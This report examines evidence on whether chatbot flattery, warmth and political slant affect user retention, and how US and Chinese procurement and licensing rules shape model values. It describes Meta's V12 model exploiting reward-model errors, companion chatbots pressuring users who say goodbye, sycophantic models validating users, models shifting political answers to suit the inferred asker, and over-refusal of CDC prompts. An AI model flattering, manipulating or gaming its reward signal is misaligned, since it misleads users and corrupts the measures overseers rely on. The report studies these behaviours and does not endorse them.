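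The comparison also exaggerates the appeal of flattery. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues told the other model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have been reacting against the scolding as much as enjoying the praise, and few developers would be choosing between those two personalities.

Some participants called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair", about as often as others said this of the critical model. This supports the idea that flattery works best when people don't recognize it. Tone also mattered in the first experiment, where agreement raised people's intention to return by less when the response was written like a message from a close friend, although this result was only just statistically significant.

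*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In one, 500 people described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with each of three unlabeled models. One was sycophantic, one challenged the user's views, and one was neutral, giving several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. When asked which model they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

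That is a large advantage. If the other two models split the remaining 45.4% evenly, the sycophantic model's utility edge in the logit model is about 0.88, enough to win 71% of a two-model market. But participants chose after only three exchanges with each model, all about personal problems, and did not pay to use any of the models. People who want help with other tasks, such as a spreadsheet, might choose differently.

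Nearly half of the participants preferred a model that didn't flatter them. Those who chose the sycophantic model tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A single personality therefore can't suit everyone, and removing all flattery will please some users but disappoint others.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which they randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three models or to a group that used no AI. Those with a model discussed personal topics with it in 12 sessions. Participants with the sycophantic model felt more understood from the start than those with the neutral one, and the gap grew during the trial. They showed no sign of tiring of the flattery, at least over three weeks.

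By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7 against 5.70).

However, the trial can't show whether flattery keeps customers. About 16% of the people assigned to an AI model didn't complete all 12 sessions, with no significant difference between conditions. But participants were paid and got a $10 bonus for finishing, so they had a reason to keep using a model they disliked.

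### Retention on companion apps

Companion apps, whose chatbots play friends, partners or fictional characters, provide better evidence on whether people come back. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment by Chai, one of these apps, that followed new users for 30 days. At each turn the chatbot wrote several possible replies, and a second, smaller model picked the one it predicted would be best received.

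The researchers trained three versions of the smaller model. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the last whether both would happen. The researchers compared the chatbot using each version with the same chatbot without a picker.

| What the picker predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
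|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative and have a margin of about 4.5 points. For example, if 10% of users would normally still be active after 30 days, the best picker would raise that to about 13%. The improvement grew over the month, so the benefit didn't come only from first impressions.

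Choosing replies that users were less likely to reject improved retention about twice as much as choosing replies that prolonged the conversation, even though it barely made conversations longer. A company that judges a personality by time spent in each chat could therefore choose one that retains fewer users. The experiment also provides little evidence about warmth itself. The systems that chose the replies learned from users' behavior, and the chatbot was weak by current standards, so much of the gain may have come from filtering out replies that made no sense.

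Chai's researchers later measured the average time spent per visiting user because, they reasoned in *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), engaging conversations hold people for longer. Chatbots can also hold people by making it awkward to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 replies to users' goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps. Some chatbots pressed the user with more questions, implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. Such replies might add a few minutes to a chat but make the user less keen to open the app again.

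Meta has published the most detailed recent tests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024 and tested each on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight increased both of Meta's engagement measures. Roughly, "breadth" is how regularly people used the characters during the week, and "depth" is how much they used them if they used them at all. One of the best versions, V14, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

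The increases in engagement can't be credited to a warmer tone alone. From the first version to the last, the share of responses with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. But the model also refused fewer harmless requests, followed instructions better, and gained the ability to create images. In a separate test, letting users request images increased breadth by 1.7%.

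One version, V12, did show the danger of pushing too far for approval. Meta used reward models to predict which replies people would prefer. On prompts from real users, these models rated V12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. Yet in the live test V12 left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the model to exploit errors in the predictions. They also noted its heavy use of emojis, but emojis had already surged in V11, which raised depth by 18.2%. Excessive cheerfulness may have put some users off V12, but the tests don't establish that.

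### GPT-5 and the "Code Orange" memo

OpenAI's next large change to ChatGPT's personality came with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Mental health experts who compared the two models judged GPT-5 safer. Some of the users who complained that it was cold felt they had lost a friend.

In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of it from four employees who had access to OpenAI's internal messages. They quote Turley as writing that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", and paraphrase him as saying that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Gizmodo repeated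 these details in December, when OpenAI declared a more urgent "code red", but took them from the Times.

The message shows that the person in charge of ChatGPT thought its personality was reducing its usage, but it doesn't prove that this was true. Other factors may have reduced usage too. GPT-5 had disappointed users who expected a larger jump in capability, and Google's Gemini was becoming a stronger competitor. OpenAI still acted on the belief by letting customers choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and by announcing that it would relax some restrictions for adults.

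### Who wanted GPT-4o back?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, prompting protests under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI restored the model, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of that first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people explicitly put personality ahead of capability, including one who wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Others were angry mainly that OpenAI had taken away their choice, a complaint that could have arisen even if the model had been much less likable.

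A larger study, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), covers the whole dispute, using a language model to classify 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its responses, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. These figures overlap because a post could have two reasons. Only 2.3% of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about moving to another model or finding some other way to keep using GPT-4o.

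That small percentage could mean that few protesters were planning to leave, or that people who had already left had stopped posting. Both studies selected posts by the protest's hashtag, so they can't show how most ChatGPT users felt. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each, and Lai's came from only 381.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 occasions on which companies changed or withdrew AI companions, including GPT-4o's removal. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings increased immediately in the related Reddit communities. Apart from complete shutdowns and losses of access, the study included only changes that had provoked a documented backlash, so its results overstate the effect of a typical update. Users who are this attached to a companion may put up with changes they hate because they can't take the relationship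 to a competitor.

### Did usage fall after GPT-4o's retirement?

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. The announcement set off another backlash from users, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributed partly to the newer model's comparatively cold personality. OpenAI (2026) said that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

This figure understates how many people would have liked to use GPT-4o, because free users couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Subscribers also had to select it over the default, and Wu notes that from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model even when they had. Still, most people had accepted the replacement, whether they preferred it or just never changed the setting.

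The available usage data show no clear drop from the retirement. Before it, ChatGPT's share of chatbot app use was already falling by about 2 points a month, from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to the February edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Apptopia put its share of the US market at 38.1% in April 2026, a loss of about 2.4 points a month since January.

The slightly faster decline may have had nothing to do with GPT-4o. Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that uninstalls over OpenAI's deal were surging by February 28, two weeks after the model's retirement. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also describes rising consumer use in the first quarter, and in March Apptopia (2026) put ChatGPT's churn, the rate at which an app loses users, at 25%, the lowest of the chatbots it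 tracked.

The effect would hardly have shown up in market data, because ChatGPT would have lost only 0.1% of its users even if everyone who still chose GPT-4o had left on the same day. To detect a loss that small, researchers would need OpenAI's own records to compare subscription renewals among those users with renewals among similar subscribers who had already moved to newer models.

GPT-4o's fans had more influence through their complaints than through their numbers. OpenAI said their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including improvements to personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. In terms of the Price equation, selection could have moved at most a thousandth of users, while the developer's edits changed the default model for nearly all of them.

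### When flattery becomes a liability

A developer can still lose money and goodwill over a personality that increases usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 cases in which someone went through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine went to the hospital. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one from the parents of a teenager who had talked with ChatGPT about suicide. In December 2025, US states warned Meta, Microsoft, Google, Apple and others that "delusional outputs" from chatbots could violate the law (Fortune, 2025).

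Frequent use is also weak evidence that a model is good for someone. OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because troubled people use chatbots more, but either way, a company that rewards getting users to return daily will count their heavy use as a success.

These harms put pressure on developers even when the affected users stay. OpenAI made GPT-5 less validating even though, by its own measures, flattery was still helping usage. Character.AI, a companion app, came under legal and regulatory pressure after a 14-year-old user's suicide. It went further than OpenAI, announcing in October 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chat, their main reason for using the app.

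## Do political slant and political disputes make users switch?

There is little evidence that a model's political slant makes many users switch. People rate an AI more highly when it shares their opinions, but use of Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok kept growing after each caused a political scandal. The largest political reaction so far, in early 2026, was to OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon rather than to ChatGPT's answers. Claude almost certainly gained users as a result, but ChatGPT lost only a small part of its audience.

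### Measuring slant with questionnaires

Researchers usually measure slant, a systematic tilt toward one political side, by giving a model a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, has 62 statements to agree or disagree with and places the respondent on an economic axis and a social one. Most large language models score left of center.

A model's measured political position depends heavily on how the researcher asks. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that the language of the test, the wording of the instructions and the answer format can all change it, so a single run is unreliable. The economic score is especially noisy because it comes from only 18 questions.

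The political slant of a model's answers also depends on how the prompt describes the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six leading models on the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to 14–43%. Presenting the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%, and presenting them as a university researcher barely changed it.

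Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that the models already treat an anonymous questioner as someone on the left. When asked to describe this person, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their answers. On 30 highly partisan questions, they predicted that this person would want the Democratic answer 75% of the time.

This is a political form of sycophancy, and it could hide a model's slant from the users most likely to object to it. A conservative whose views are obvious from the conversation may get answers well to the right of those in the audits. But few people state their party before asking a question, and subtler clues may have less effect.

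A model can also lean left on a questionnaire but not on actual decisions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a policy questionnaire that Swiss politicians answer before elections, and the models generally agreed most with left-wing parties. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, using summaries from the official voters' booklets. Gemini refused nearly every time, and most of the other eight agreed most with center and center-right parties.

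Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 40, whether the proposals were progressive or conservative. Barmettler attributes this to an aversion to change, not ideology. Some other models may have voted as centrists because they had learned the results in training. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 98% of the votes, many of which took place years before its release.

### What users notice

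Slant can affect adoption directly only if users notice it. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as biased toward Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. The answers were unlabeled, so the raters were judging the models' behavior and not the companies.

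In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a second round of ratings, covering models released by late summer 2025. This time people rated Grok the most left-leaning, even though its owner, Elon Musk, is well known for attacking "woke" AI. Gemini was the only major model they did not see as noticeably slanted.

Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted. People may call an answer unslanted because they like it, so these ratings don't prove that neutrality made the answers seem better. Telling the models to be neutral was a better test. Their answers then seemed less slanted, particularly to Republicans, and users reported greater satisfaction. Republicans also reported modestly more interest in using the models in future. A left slant may therefore lose developers some Republican customers, but this is a small effect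 on what people say they would do.

### Do people prefer an AI that agrees with them?

In *Bytes of a Feather*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the UK discuss one of five topics with a version of GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The topics included higher taxes on the rich, spending on space exploration and the use of animals in research. The researchers first asked participants for their opinions, then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against.

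Participants who shared the model's opinion rated it as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, and were more satisfied with the conversation. The effects were modest. When the model argued for a position, participants' support for that position correlated with their satisfaction at 0.22, so their opinions accounted for about 5% of the variation in satisfaction. When the model argued against the position, the correlation was −0.14.

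Participants found the model more persuasive when it agreed with them, but they changed their opinions more when it disagreed. This may just be because their opinions were further from the model's to begin with.

These results don't necessarily contradict Hall's finding that people prefer unslanted answers, because the two studies made different comparisons. Eder and colleagues always gave the model an opinion, so they could show that people prefer a model that agrees with them to one that disagrees, but not whether people prefer it to a neutral one. They also picked topics that were not too heated. Each participant saw only one version of the model, so the experiment measured ratings and could not show whether anyone would switch.

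### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google added a feature to Gemini, formerly Bard, that created images of people. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but it did so even in historical scenes where this made no sense. Many conservatives took the images as proof of political bias. Three weeks after the launch, Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, admitted that some were "inaccurate or even offensive" and said the company had paused the feature.

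Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reports that shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 5.4% after the pause, reducing its market value by $96.9 billion. The S&P 500 fell 0.3% over the same period.

However, Gemini's traffic rose. *Similarweb Takes a Look at Web Traffic to AI Chat Platforms* (Price, 2024) reported a record 51.7 million unique visitors in February. In March, the first full month after the controversy, Gemini's visits rose 37% to 433.5 million, according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT Traffic up 13% YoY, Nearly Matching 2023 Peak*. ChatGPT's visits rose roughly 11%, from about 1.6 billion to 1.77 billion.

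The 37% probably overstates Gemini's growth. March had two more days than February, so daily visits grew by only about 28%. Gemini's web address was new in February, so the total for that month may leave out visits to the old Bard site. Some visitors may also have come out of curiosity about the scandal. Monthly totals can't show whether conservatives left while a larger number of other people arrived.

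The controversy was a weak test of whether slant drives users away, because Google quickly paused the feature. People who used Gemini to write emails or summarize documents would rarely have encountered the problem. By 2025, Americans rated Gemini's political answers the most neutral of any major model's.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025, Grok wrote antisemitic posts on X, the social network it is built into, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI released a new model, Grok 4, almost immediately afterward, on July 9.

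The Grok app's revenue and downloads rose sharply after the new model's release. MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns* cites estimates from the app-data firm Appfigures that daily revenue on Apple devices rose 325% within two days of the release, to $419,000. Daily downloads rose from 52,000 before the release to 197,000 by mid-month. According to the venture capital firm a16z, mobile use rose by nearly 40% in July.

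BusinessGhana's *Grok's AI companions drove downloads* reports that Grok reached third place in the US App Store by July 12 but was 17th about a week later. Revenue held up better, with the app bringing in $6.8 million after store fees in August, up from $2.6 million in June, according to Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (2025).

The posts may still have driven people away. Within about a week, xAI had released Grok 4, a $300-a-month subscription and animated companion characters, any of which could have attracted users. If the releases had raised use by 50% and the posts had then driven off a tenth of those users, use would still have risen 35%. The figures therefore rule out only a loss large enough to cancel the gain from the releases. They also exclude people who use Grok only within X.

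### Did Grok win a partisan audience?

Musk's politics could have given Grok a loyal following on the right, like those of some news channels. Its share of the US chatbot app market rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% a year later, but other measures suggest that it then stopped growing or never grew much. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* shows Grok's share of chatbot web traffic staying at around 3% over the year to spring 2026.

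PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* describes a survey by Edison Research at SSRS, which found that 7% of US adults used Grok weekly in February 2026 and 6% in May. Over the same three months, the share using any AI platform rose from 52% to 65%. Grok's weak showing may have had nothing to do with politics, because a scandal over its sexualized images had broken out shortly before.

Grok is not most Republicans' first choice. *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, by the research firm EMI, broke down recent chatbot use by party and found the same overall ranking of platforms in each group. Among Republicans, 56% had recently used ChatGPT, compared with 51% of Democrats.

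Grok's smaller audience could still lean Republican. In a March 2026 poll of 2,021 US adults by Ipsos (2026), 5%, or about 100 people, had used Grok in the past week. A sample that size could reveal a heavily Republican audience but not a slight lean.

Even a clear political tilt among Grok's users wouldn't prove that they chose it for political reasons. Bloom, an economist at Stanford, reports in a working paper that 27.8% of Democrats used AI at least weekly in late 2025, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. The gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for education, industry and occupation. Grok's users could also differ politically from ChatGPT's for nonpolitical reasons, for instance because Grok is built into X.

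If Grok does attract conservatives, its answers probably aren't the reason, at least in 2025. That year, Americans who didn't know which model they were reading rated Grok's answers the most left-leaning. Musk's reputation is a more plausible reason, in which case conservatives would be responding to the model's maker rather than the model itself.

### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government cut ties with the company on February 27, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department of War hours later. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said the deal included the same core limits Anthropic had demanded. Some users accused OpenAI of opportunism anyway.

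Users reacted immediately. Lee found from Sensor Tower's data that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday from the day before. From Saturday to Tuesday, uninstalls averaged about three times the previous month's level. ChatGPT's one-star reviews rose 775% on Saturday. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, when the app reached first place in Apple's US App Store. Monday was the first day that more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT.

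ChatGPT's audience shrank much less. Its US daily users fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but people probably use it less at weekends anyway, and the number was only 2% below the previous week's. US website visits on Sunday fell more, by 17%. Lee gives the comparison date for the last two figures as Monday, February 23, so the weekend may explain part of both declines.

Uninstalls can quadruple without much effect on the number of users because few people delete an app on a normal day. If 0.1% of users normally delete it each day, four days at three times that rate would remove an extra 0.8%. Some of those people would keep using ChatGPT in a browser or reinstall the app later.

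A small app can grow a great deal from a larger competitor's political trouble, even if the competitor loses only a small share of its users. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60%.

### What the boycott counts mean

QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to leave ChatGPT, began in January, before the Pentagon deal. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that the campaign's Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers after the news, according to the account's operator. The campaign also claimed 2.5 million signatures, but people who signed may never have had a ChatGPT account, or may have kept theirs.

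Even if every signature had come from a user who then left, OpenAI would have lost only about 0.3% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users. Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* considers a larger loss, in which ten million people quit, 5% of them paying users. OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month, which over a full year would be 0.4% of the $30 billion it aimed to earn that year. Boycotters may be heavier users than average, but even if they were four times as likely to pay, the loss would be only about 1.6%.

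Some of them had reasons other than the Pentagon deal. Axios notes that people on social media also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting President Trump. Others may have left because OpenAI was putting ads in ChatGPT.

### Other reasons for Claude's rise

Claude was already climbing the App Store rankings before the dispute. It ranked 124th on January 28, according to Lee, and 42nd just before Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking the ads in ChatGPT, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude stayed in the top ten after the commercials ran, but Lee's figures imply that it was still below 20th on February 22.

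Anthropic had also released new models and business products, and a feature for importing memories from other assistants made it easier to switch to Claude. ChatGPT had been losing market share for a year. These factors don't explain why Claude's downloads jumped on the same days the dispute peaked, so the dispute almost certainly caused much of that jump. It is much harder to say how much the dispute contributed to Claude's growth over the following months.

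Publicity may have helped Claude as much as approval did. Many people had never heard of Claude before it appeared in the news, and some may have tried it out of curiosity without caring about military contracts. Gemini's US downloads also rose 9% as the dispute peaked, although Google was not involved.

### Did Claude keep its gains?

Polls avoid some of the problems with app data because they also count people who use a service without its app. The research group Epoch AI and Ipsos asked US adults three times in spring 2026 which AI services they had used in the past week.

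| Interview dates | Respondents | Used Claude | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3–5 | 2,021 | 3.0% | 2.4–3.6% |
| March 13–15 | 2,028 | 4.4% | 3.7–5.2% |
| April 3–5 | 1,020 | 4.3% | 3.4–5.4% |

The first poll came after the dispute had begun and may include some people who had just switched, so it doesn't measure Claude's use before the dispute.

The rise could also be chance. Epoch AI's one-sided test for an upward trend gave a p-value of 0.0448, meaning that if Claude's use were flat, a trend at least this strong would turn up about 4.5% of the time. A two-sided test, which checks for declines as well as growth, would give about 0.09, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

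The analysis tested ten services, including Claude, and ten independent tests at that cutoff have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. After correcting for this, Epoch AI found no significant trend for any service, though it regards the Claude test as planned in advance. Epoch AI does not attribute the increase to any event.

Even if the rise in Claude use from 3.0% to 4.4% of adults was real, it was small compared with the 31% who had used ChatGPT in the first poll. If every additional Claude user had stopped using ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost about 4.5% of its weekly users. Many probably kept using both, since about one in five chatbot users had more than one chatbot app installed.

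The Edison survey, which began before the dispute, found that weekly use of Claude rose from 4% of US adults in February to 9% in May. Claude would have reached only 5% if it had grown in line with overall AI use. But DeepSeek rose from 1% to 4% over the same period without a comparable dispute, which suggests that people were trying more chatbots in general.

Web data also suggest that Claude's growth began earlier. Claude's share of clicks from chatbots to other websites more than doubled in March, from 1.37% to 2.91%, but it had already more than quadrupled between April 2025 and February (Statcounter, 2026). Gemini gained a larger share of chatbot visits than Claude over the year to spring 2026, rising from 7.3% to 26.7% while Claude rose from 1.4% to nearly 8%.

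Claude still had about a tenth of the market at the end of May, according to Sensor Tower, so its audience did not collapse after the news coverage faded. But YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026) reports that in August more US users still preferred ChatGPT than any other AI tool. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes another poll in October, but the wording of its questions had changed, so its results are hard to compare with those from the spring.

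These totals can't show whether the people who installed Claude during the dispute were still using it months later. To find out, researchers would need to track those people and compare them with users who had joined a few weeks earlier. If the people who joined during the dispute left sooner, the dispute would have brought in mostly curious visitors and short-term protesters.

Opinions of OpenAI have become much more partisan. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of company reputations that Axios (2026) published in May, OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with a 1-point gap in 2024. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though Trump had called it a "Radical Left AI company". But a poor reputation doesn't necessarily stop people from using a product. In EMI's survey, ChatGPT was the most used chatbot among Democrats as well as Republicans.

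## Can government purchasing rules favor some model values?

Government purchasing rules can keep public agencies from using a model because of its values or its developer's values. But the US government probably buys too little AI directly to make a large developer change the model that everyone else uses. It has tried two such rules. A 2025 order requires federal agencies to buy politically neutral language models, though it mostly requires paperwork from vendors. The Pentagon's requirement that AI be available for "any lawful use" was much stricter, and by October 2026 it had ended the military's use of Claude.

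### How a purchasing rule works

A purchasing rule starts with a contract term, such as a promise that a model won't favor one political party. The agency needs evidence that the vendor has kept the promise, which might be test results or just a description of how the developer trained the model. It also needs a penalty, usually the loss of the contract. In the logit model, a vendor that fails to comply is no longer an option for that buyer, so its share there falls to zero however good or cheap its AI model is.

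The developer can refuse to comply, make a separate version for the government, or change the model for all its customers. Suppose it earns $100 million a year from the government and $30 billion from everyone else, and a separate version would cost $10 million a year. If it refused, it would lose the $100 million. Changing the model for everyone would save the $10 million, but if that drove away 0.04% of its other sales, it would lose $12 million. The developer would therefore make a separate version unless its other customers liked the change or didn't care.

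Some developers already offer governments separate models and terms of use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, describes Claude Gov, a set of models the department has used since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the department were also looser than its commercial terms and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations.

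The same ruling describes how the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, and the court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. Over-refusal led to a special arrangement for one customer that the public would not have noticed.

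### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

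The last requirement covers only political judgments that a developer builds in intentionally and does not disclose. It does not cover a model that leans left only because of the text it learned from. The order lets vendors comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.

The Office of Management and Budget had 120 days to issue guidance on the order and did so three weeks late, on December 11, 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires every new contract for a language model to include terms on the two principles. Agencies should add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report biased answers. The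 guidance expires after two years unless the office decides otherwise.

Every vendor must provide its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model such as a model card, user guides, and a way for users to send feedback. Large developers already publish most of this. An agency may also request more, including:

- the system prompt and the kinds of output that safety filters block
- results of the vendor's own tests for political bias
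- any training that took place outside the United States
- any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules.

Neither document sets a passing score or names a test. Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A model's measured slant can change with the wording of the questions, so a vendor evaluating its own model could choose wording that makes the model look less slanted.

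The penalties are tougher. If a vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract and, under the order, charge the vendor for removing the model. That could deter a small vendor that sells mostly to the government.

The guidance also has large exemptions. It encourages agencies to apply the principles to national security systems but doesn't require them to, so much military and intelligence use falls outside the rule. Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to models they get under a free, open-source license, though they should check these models before use. Contractors may use any model for their own administrative work.

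Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the rule has changed any model. The guidance doesn't require agencies to publish what vendors submit or to announce which models they turn down. A developer could add a sentence about neutrality to the system prompt of its government version without telling the public or its competitors.

### Does the order correct a bias or impose one?

Supporters of the order can point to real failures. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which matches the Gemini episode of 2024, and another that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other groups. Americans in both parties have judged most leading models to lean left, and they were more satisfied with the answers when researchers told the models to be neutral. A government has a further reason to want neutrality, since people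 can't switch tax offices the way they can switch chatbots.

The main objection to the order is that it defines bias one-sidedly. The order names only one ideology, DEI, and defines it to include the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model could hardly summarize the research on unconscious bias, including criticism of it, without using the concept. The budget office's guidance is more even-handed than the order because its version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI".

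Brookings contrasts Trump's position with President Biden's. Biden's AI order warned that irresponsible use of AI had worsened inequities and caused new kinds of discrimination, while Trump called Biden's focus on equity toxic. Two successive administrations therefore had nearly opposite views of which bias needed correcting. This gives developers another reason to keep the government's version of a model separate, because rewriting a system prompt after an election is much easier than retraining a model.

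The two principles can also conflict. When the evidence on a disputed question favors one party's view, a truthful answer may look partisan to the other party's supporters, and someone at the agency has to decide which principle matters more. So far, the objection is stronger against the order's definition of bias than against the guidance, which mostly has agencies collect documents. The objection would become much more serious if agencies started terminating contracts over particular answers, because the wording gives them wide discretion.

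### Licensing in China

China's rules go much further, because they cover AI services for the general public as well as those the state buys. Under measures in force since August 2023, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values". Developers whose services could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a technical standard published in 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

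A Chinese developer can't satisfy Chinese rules by making a special version for officials, because it needs approval to offer a model to the public. The US order doesn't cover the consumer market, and it states that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how private-market models work. But a Chinese developer selling to a US agency might have to disclose the changes it made to comply with China's rules.

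### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

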